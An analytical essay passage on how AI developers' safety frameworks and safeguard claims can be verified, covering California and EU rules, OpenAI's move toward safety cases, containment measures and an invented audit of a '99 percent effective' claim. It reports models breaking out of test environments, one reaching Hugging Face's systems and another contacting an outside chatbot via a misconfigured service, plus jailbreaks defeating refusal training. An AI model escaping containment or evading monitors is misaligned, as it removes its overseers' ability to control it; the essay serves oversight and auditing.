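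The low score for outside verification is more worrying than the missing numbers. If a company promised a jailbreak success rate below 1 percent and chose the test jailbreaks itself, it could meet the limit the same way the M85's makers met theirs. Even a vague promise would be more informative if an outside team were free to test the safeguard with new attacks.

The law may also discourage precise promises. California requires large developers to publish a framework and can fine them up to $1 million each time they break it, though it is unclear what counts as a violation. If a company commits to a number, the state can easily prove a violation, whereas the company can always argue that it "sufficiently minimized" a risk. In Europe, developers can show that they comply with the AI Act by signing a code of practice, which requires them to send a framework to the EU's AI Office. The office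 can then read the framework, but it cannot learn a safeguard's failure rate from a written policy.

Some frameworks also let a company weaken its safeguards if a competitor releases an equally dangerous model without them, because a safeguard averts little harm when people can easily switch to another model. But if every company bases its safeguards on its competitors' safeguards, the standard can fall without anyone deciding that more risk is acceptable.

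### OpenAI's move towards safety cases

OpenAI has gradually promised more documentation. In 2025 it introduced Safeguards Reports, in which it would verify that its safeguards work. An internal group would review these reports before a release. A year later, in its *Frontier Governance Framework*, OpenAI committed to documenting why it considers a model's risks acceptable and what foreseeable conditions would invalidate that justification. The second part is especially useful because an auditor who read "this argument fails if a universal jailbreak becomes public" would know what to look for. But OpenAI still uses "holistic judgment" to decide whether a model has reached a dangerous level of ability, and no numerical limit applies to the safeguards.

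In July 2026 an OpenAI research model broke out of its test environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that by August OpenAI was revising its Preparedness Framework. On 28 September OpenAI argued in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* that developers should need structured safety documentation to continue training their most advanced models. Ideally these documents would be safety cases, which OpenAI called an "aspirational north star" because it doubted it could yet make them as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power. It was still working on a framework for them. In November it published *Managing frontier AI risk*, which requires a safety review of the model and its safeguards before the model moves from research to use by staff, and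 again before public release.

A safety case can include both a maximum failure rate and a list of required features as evidence, but it is not the same as either. Clymer and colleagues' example works like a rate rule because the imaginary developer has to estimate a yearly risk and keep it below a limit. Many of OpenAI's new measures are closer to design rules. The Japanese news site 日本時事新聞 (2026) reports in *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* that the company trains its most advanced models without an internet connection and can stop a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order. The output also stops if the system that carries out such orders breaks down. An inspector could test all of this in an afternoon by trying to reach a website, giving an order to stop and switching off the control system.

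An incident in September shows what such an inspection could miss. During training, a model got through a hole in an existing barrier by using a badly configured address service to send questions to an outside chatbot. OpenAI's monitors noticed within 15 minutes and a person began to investigate three minutes later, but staff did not stop the task for two and a half hours. A 35-second limit would have done little to shorten most of that delay, because the limit applies only after somebody gives the order to stop. OpenAI has since added two more barriers. It now also stops a task automatically if its monitors detect a connection, and uses its strongest models to search for further holes.

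These measures mainly contain a model during research. After release, OpenAI relies more on the model's training, on filters and on investigations of misuse, whose failure rates are much harder for an inspector to observe. Outsiders may soon see more of these safeguards. In November, OpenAI began a pilot in which Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce evaluate its safeguards and monitoring from inside the company, as described in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. It has also backed California bills on independent safety assessments and standards for AI auditors. The assessors' value will depend on whether they can choose their own tests and publish results that the company dislikes.

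### Checking a claim of "99 percent effective"

Regulators and boards will keep receiving percentages whatever rules they choose. They can use six questions to judge how far to trust a percentage. The Army answered none of them in its public reply about the XM1208. In the following invented example, a company claims that its chatbot's safeguards are 99 percent effective against requests for help with poisons.

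| Question | The company's answer | Effect on the claim |
|---|---|---|
| Measured on what? | 2,000 requests, 50 from each of 40 templates; 20 counted as failures | The failure rate is 1 percent, but the sample is worth far fewer than 2,000 independent requests |
| By whom? | Its own staff; an outside team then spent 30 hours and found a jailbreak that gets past refusal training 40 percent of the time | The 1 percent does not apply to determined users |
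| Under which conditions? | Single requests in English, in the chat app | The test is no guide to long conversations, other languages or the programming interface |
| Counting which failures? | Complete instructions only; another 30 replies gave useful partial help | There were 50 failures, or 2.5 percent |
| How many demands on each layer? | The model refused 1,900 requests; the output filter received 100 harmful replies and stopped 50 | Refusal training failed on 5 percent of its demands and the filter on 50 percent |
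| Checked after release how? | A monthly audit of 100,000 conversations; the grader caught 30 of 50 planted cases | The audit finds about 60 percent of failures, if the planted cases resemble real ones |

If requests from the same template tend to succeed or fail together (a ρ of 0.1), the 2,000 requests provide about as much information as 340 independent ones, and the failure rate could plausibly be from 1 to 5 percent. With the jailbreak, requests get past refusal training 40 percent of the time, and the filter misses half of the resulting harmful replies, so about 20 percent of requests succeed. This estimate assumes the filter does no worse on jailbroken replies than on other harmful replies, which the company should test by running several thousand jailbroken replies through it.

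The company can therefore claim that its safeguards stop roughly 95 to 99 percent of simple requests in the chat app, and about 80 percent of requests from someone who knows the jailbreak. A board could approve the chatbot on that basis if it also required the monthly audit, a deadline for fixing new jailbreaks and a separate test before opening the programming interface.

If the company wanted to publish the model's weights, the same answers would give the board much less assurance. Users could run the model without the output filter, so the failure rate would start at about 5 percent for simple requests and 40 percent with the jailbreak, then rise as people trained the refusals away. The last question would have no good answer because there would be no common log to audit. The board would have to base its decision on what the model can do without any safeguards.
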